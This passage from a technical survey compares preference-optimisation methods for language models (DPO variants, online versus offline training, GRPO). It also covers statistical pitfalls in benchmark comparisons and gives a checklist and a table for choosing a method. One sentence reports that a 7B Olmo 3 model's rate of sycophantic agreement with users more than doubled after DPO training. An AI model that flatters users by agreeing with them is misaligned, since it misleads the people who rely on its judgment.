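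Giving every method identical settings isn't fair either. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds each, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.1. No variant was significantly better than DPO on GSM8K, and SimPO scored 11.5 points lower. But this β is far below the values used in the SimPO paper, so the low score is weak evidence about the method.

ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, but DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and after the correction for 19 comparisons, ORPO would have needed a lead of about six points to be significant. The experiment makes very large gains at these settings unlikely, but it can't show that the variants are equal. At 7 billion parameters, where Li trained only small added adapters, SimPO went from worst to best, scoring 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%.

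Li also found that a bug in passing the random seed to the data loader had made supposedly different runs identical, so a reported spread of exactly zero between seeds is a reason to check the code.

The same loss can give very different gains depending on the source of the responses. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with DPO on several datasets. A mixture of preference data made for OLMo 2 raised the model's average score on seven benchmarks by 3.2 points. Five datasets that each used one model for the chosen responses and another for the rejected ones raised it by 0.15 to 1.3 points.

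### The "Blur" study

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison of offline losses in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They tested eight methods using the same two stages of training, supervised fine-tuning on about 208,000 UltraChat conversations followed by preference training on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. For each method they searched at least six values of β and usually three or four learning rates. The whole project took 651 GPU-days.

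The methods can be classified by how they score a response and by whether their loss is pairwise or pointwise. The score is based either on the log-ratio to a reference model or on the odds that ORPO uses. SimPO has no reference model, but it can be treated as having a uniform one.

This section introduces three more pointwise methods: APO-Zero, Cal-DPO and ASFT. APO-Zero raises the chosen response's implicit reward and lowers the rejected one's in separate terms. Cal-DPO gives the log-ratio a target of 1/(2β) for the chosen response and −1/(2β) for the rejected one, but its loss also contains a pairwise term, so it is debatable whether it counts as pointwise. ASFT is a pointwise counterpart of ORPO. Its preference loss is −log q_w − log(1 − q_l), where q_w and q_l are the typical per-token probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses.

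ORPO and ASFT normally combine fine-tuning and preference training, so Gorbatovski and colleagues first had to separate the stages. With Llama 3.1 8B, this raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Keeping ORPO's likelihood term after a separate fine-tuning stage gave only 13.4%. The team then multiplied the log-odds by a β, which neither method originally had. Tuning β added another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT in the main experiment.

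The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates for the two Llama models and average accuracy on six mathematics tests for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. "Best three" is a method's mean score across its three best settings.

| Method | Loss | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 8B, best three | Qwen 14B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.43 | 26.82 | 26.16 | 32.78 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.24 | 28.18 | 27.07 | 32.27 |
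| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.56 | 27.65 | 26.99 | 31.48 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.67 | 28.25 | 25.67 | 32.77 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.36 | 23.15 | 22.52 | 30.81 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.33 | 23.21 | 22.51 | 30.79 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.62 | 23.19 | 22.75 | 30.97 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.63 | 20.82 | 20.26 | 30.78 |

On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the pairwise methods scored an average of 5.1 points higher than the pointwise methods, and every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. The same separation appeared on Mistral 7B. The gap was only 0.5 points on the smaller Llama. On mathematics, it was 0.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 1.5 for the larger Qwen. On Reddit summaries, all the methods except ASFT won over 90% of comparisons, so that task was too easy to separate them.

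The comparison between ORPO and ASFT provides the cleanest evidence because both use the same score. ORPO, which uses a pairwise loss, does 7.4 points better on the larger Llama. DPO and ORPO both use a pairwise loss but with different scores, and they differ by 1.4 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested two further scores in both forms on mathematics. The pairwise form did better by 2.4 and 0.9 points on the 14-billion-parameter model, but by only 0.2 and 0.3 on the smaller one.

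No pairwise method is clearly best. ORPO has the best single result on the larger Llama but comes last of the four when we average each method's three best settings. The best of many noisy runs is partly due to luck, and ORPO's top settings varied more than the others'.

To test the group difference, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared the observed split with all 70 ways of dividing eight methods into two groups of four. The observed split gave the largest gap on all four chat measures for the larger Llama, so p = 1/70 = 0.014. This test does not account for variation between training runs. The methods are also not independent samples, since most are modifications of one another.

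Shifting all the scores for a prompt by the same amount changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one. The proposed explanation is that a model with a pointwise loss therefore uses some of its capacity to fit the right level for each prompt, which is where β log Z(x) would otherwise appear. In a simulation with tiny networks and an artificial bias for some prompts, the gap was clearest with three hidden units and disappeared with more than four. This fits the small gap on the easy summarisation task and on the weakest model, but results from such small networks may not carry over to language models.

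Gorbatovski and colleagues used only fixed pairs and did not include KTO, BCO or DRO. Their results are a good reason to keep pairs together, but they are not evidence against pointwise losses when only single labels exist. They are also a reason to be wary of poorly tuned baselines, because DPO's best β on the larger Llama was 0.003, while the common default is 0.1.

### Fresh responses against fixed ones

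In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters where the responses come from. They compared offline and online training, using the IPO loss for both. The offline version trained on a fixed dataset, while the online version trained on pairs sampled from the current policy and labelled by a preference model that had been trained on the same dataset.

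Online training gave higher win rates than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting model on four datasets, and its peak win rates were also higher. This was true even though the offline method's settings were chosen by a search, while the online method used one fixed configuration. However, the methods were matched only on KL divergence, and online training needs much more computation.

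The study examined five explanations for the gap between online and offline training: wider coverage of possible responses, better responses, more accurate classification of pairs, the contrastive form of the loss, and model size. None was convincing. Offline policies were better at identifying the preferred response in a pair but wrote worse responses, so accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor way to compare methods. Offline training did improve when the data came from a distribution close to the starting policy. The experiments used T5 models, which are now old, but later work on stronger models suggests the same conclusions.

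Lanchantin and colleagues started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how often they copied the latest weights to the model that generates responses. Offline DPO never updated that model, online DPO updated it after every step, and semi-online DPO updated it every few steps. They trained separately on mathematics and chat.

| Method | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4o) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o) |
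|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

The starting model generated the offline responses, so unfamiliar text cannot explain the gap, but those responses became out of date as training changed the policy. Updating the generator only every 100 steps was enough to reach 58.9 on mathematics but was unstable for chat. The reported errors on Math500, 1.1 to 1.6 points, come from sampling answers repeatedly and do not include variation between training runs. The large gap between offline and online training is therefore credible, but the small differences among the last three rows are not.

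### DPO against reinforcement learning

Many comparisons of DPO with reinforcement learning change both the algorithm and the data, because the reinforcement learning method generates new responses during training and DPO does not. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) used the same prompts and automatic checkers for both, starting from 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models. GRPO consistently beat DPO at following precise instructions. DPO learned from pairs of sampled responses in which one met every constraint and the other failed at least one. GRPO kept sampling new responses throughout training, so part of its lead may come from fresher data.

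Li's results have the same limitation. A version of GRPO reached 58.0% on GSM8K with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 49.1% for DPO and 54.4% for plain supervised fine-tuning. On MATH, a harder mathematics test, five methods scored within 0.54 points of one another, and GRPO came fourth. GRPO's advantage was therefore specific to the kind of problem in the training data.

The difference between DPO and reinforcement learning is small when both learn online. Online DPO and GRPO were about equal in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, while a partly online DPO was 2.5 points behind GRPO in the mathematics experiments on ReNCE. Offline DPO is clearly weaker than reinforcement learning on tasks with an automatic checker, but most of the gap seems to come from the age of its data rather than its loss.

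DPO's memory advantage has also narrowed. Liu and colleagues list GRPO, RLOO, ReMax and Reinforce++ as methods that avoid PPO's extra critic model. DPO still needs only two responses per prompt in each training step, while GRPO trains on a whole group. Semi-online DPO can also generate many responses in parallel between updates.

### Where released models use DPO

Open post-training recipes now usually place DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes this order for both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) follows it for OLMo 2 1B, with one round of reinforcement learning on mathematics and instruction following and another on mathematics alone. SmolLM3 (2025) used supervised fine-tuning and DPO but no reinforcement learning.

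*Olmo 3* gives the clearest reason for including DPO. After supervised fine-tuning, training Olmo further to imitate reasoning responses from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model made it worse. Pairing the same responses with much poorer ones for DPO made them useful again. The paper also reports that reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than directly after fine-tuning. The next table shows results for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo reasoning model at each training stage.

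| Test | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Longer reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO produced most of the gain in coding and all of the gain in chat, but it made instruction following slightly worse. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks reversed that loss, but longer training removed the entire chat gain. DPO therefore remains useful for tasks whose answers a program can't check, and as preparation for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

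These benchmarks also miss some side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning.

### Does a gap of two points mean anything?

Suppose DPO scores 48.5, 50.0 and 51.5 with three training seeds, and a new method scores 50.5, 52.0 and 53.5. The means are 50 and 52, and both standard deviations are 1.5. The standard error of the difference is

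√(1.5²/3 + 1.5²/3) = 1.22.

With three runs per method there are four degrees of freedom, so a 95% interval for the gap extends 2.78 standard errors either way, from −1.4 to 5.4 points. The p-value is 0.18. The new method may well be better, but six runs are too few to establish that. About ten seeds per method would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of two points.

If the standard deviations were 0.4, the interval would run from 1.1 to 2.9 and the gap would be convincing. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports spreads of about this size, 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds. As a rule of thumb, with three seeds each, the gap has to exceed about 2.3 standard deviations to be convincing.

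Evaluation adds error beyond the variation between seeds. When the Olmo developers evaluated the same models three times, AlpacaEval scores had a standard deviation of 1.24 points. The difference between two evaluations of the same model would therefore have a standard deviation of 1.75 points.

A wider search can also produce a gap by luck. If every setting is equally good and each run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 24 settings will score about 2.9 points above the true mean, and the best of four about 1.5. A method with 24 trials would then seem 1.4 points better than a baseline with four. Rerunning the selected settings with new seeds removes this advantage.

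### A checklist for claimed improvements

1. The baseline had as many tuning runs as the new method, and its best β and learning rate are not at the edge of the range.
2. Both methods started from the same model and used the same responses. If the new method generated its own, the comparison includes online DPO.
3. The results cover at least three training seeds, and the gap is large compared with their spread.
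4. The developers chose settings and checkpoints on different prompts from those in the final test.
5. Win rates come with response lengths, and a second judge gives the same order.
6. The gain also appears on another model size and on a task outside the training data.
7. If the paper credits a better normaliser, it includes a run that replaces the normaliser with a constant and changes nothing else.

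Few papers pass every test. Failing the first or second is the most serious, because extra seeds cannot repair an unfair comparison.

### Choosing a method

| Available data | No budget for new responses | Budget for new responses |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | DPO, with length averaging if lengths differ a lot | Semi-online DPO, with a reward model or judge to label the pairs |
| Several ranked responses per prompt | MC-PO | Semi-online DPO |
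| Single good or bad labels | KTO, or BCO if the two groups have different prompts | A reward model trained on the labels, then semi-online DPO |
| Numerical scores | DRO | QRPO if a few reference responses per prompt are affordable, REBEL if generation can continue during training |
| An automatic checker | DPO on existing pairs of right and wrong answers | DPO followed by GRPO, or semi-online DPO if memory is short |

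If memory is limited, storing the reference log-probabilities or training only adapters is usually better than switching to a method without a reference model. ORPO can save a training stage, but Gorbatovski and colleagues got much better results when they fine-tuned the model separately before applying it.

If there is money for only one improvement to an offline DPO run, it is best spent on a small search over β and the learning rate. The next best improvement is to generate new responses from the trained model, label them and train again.
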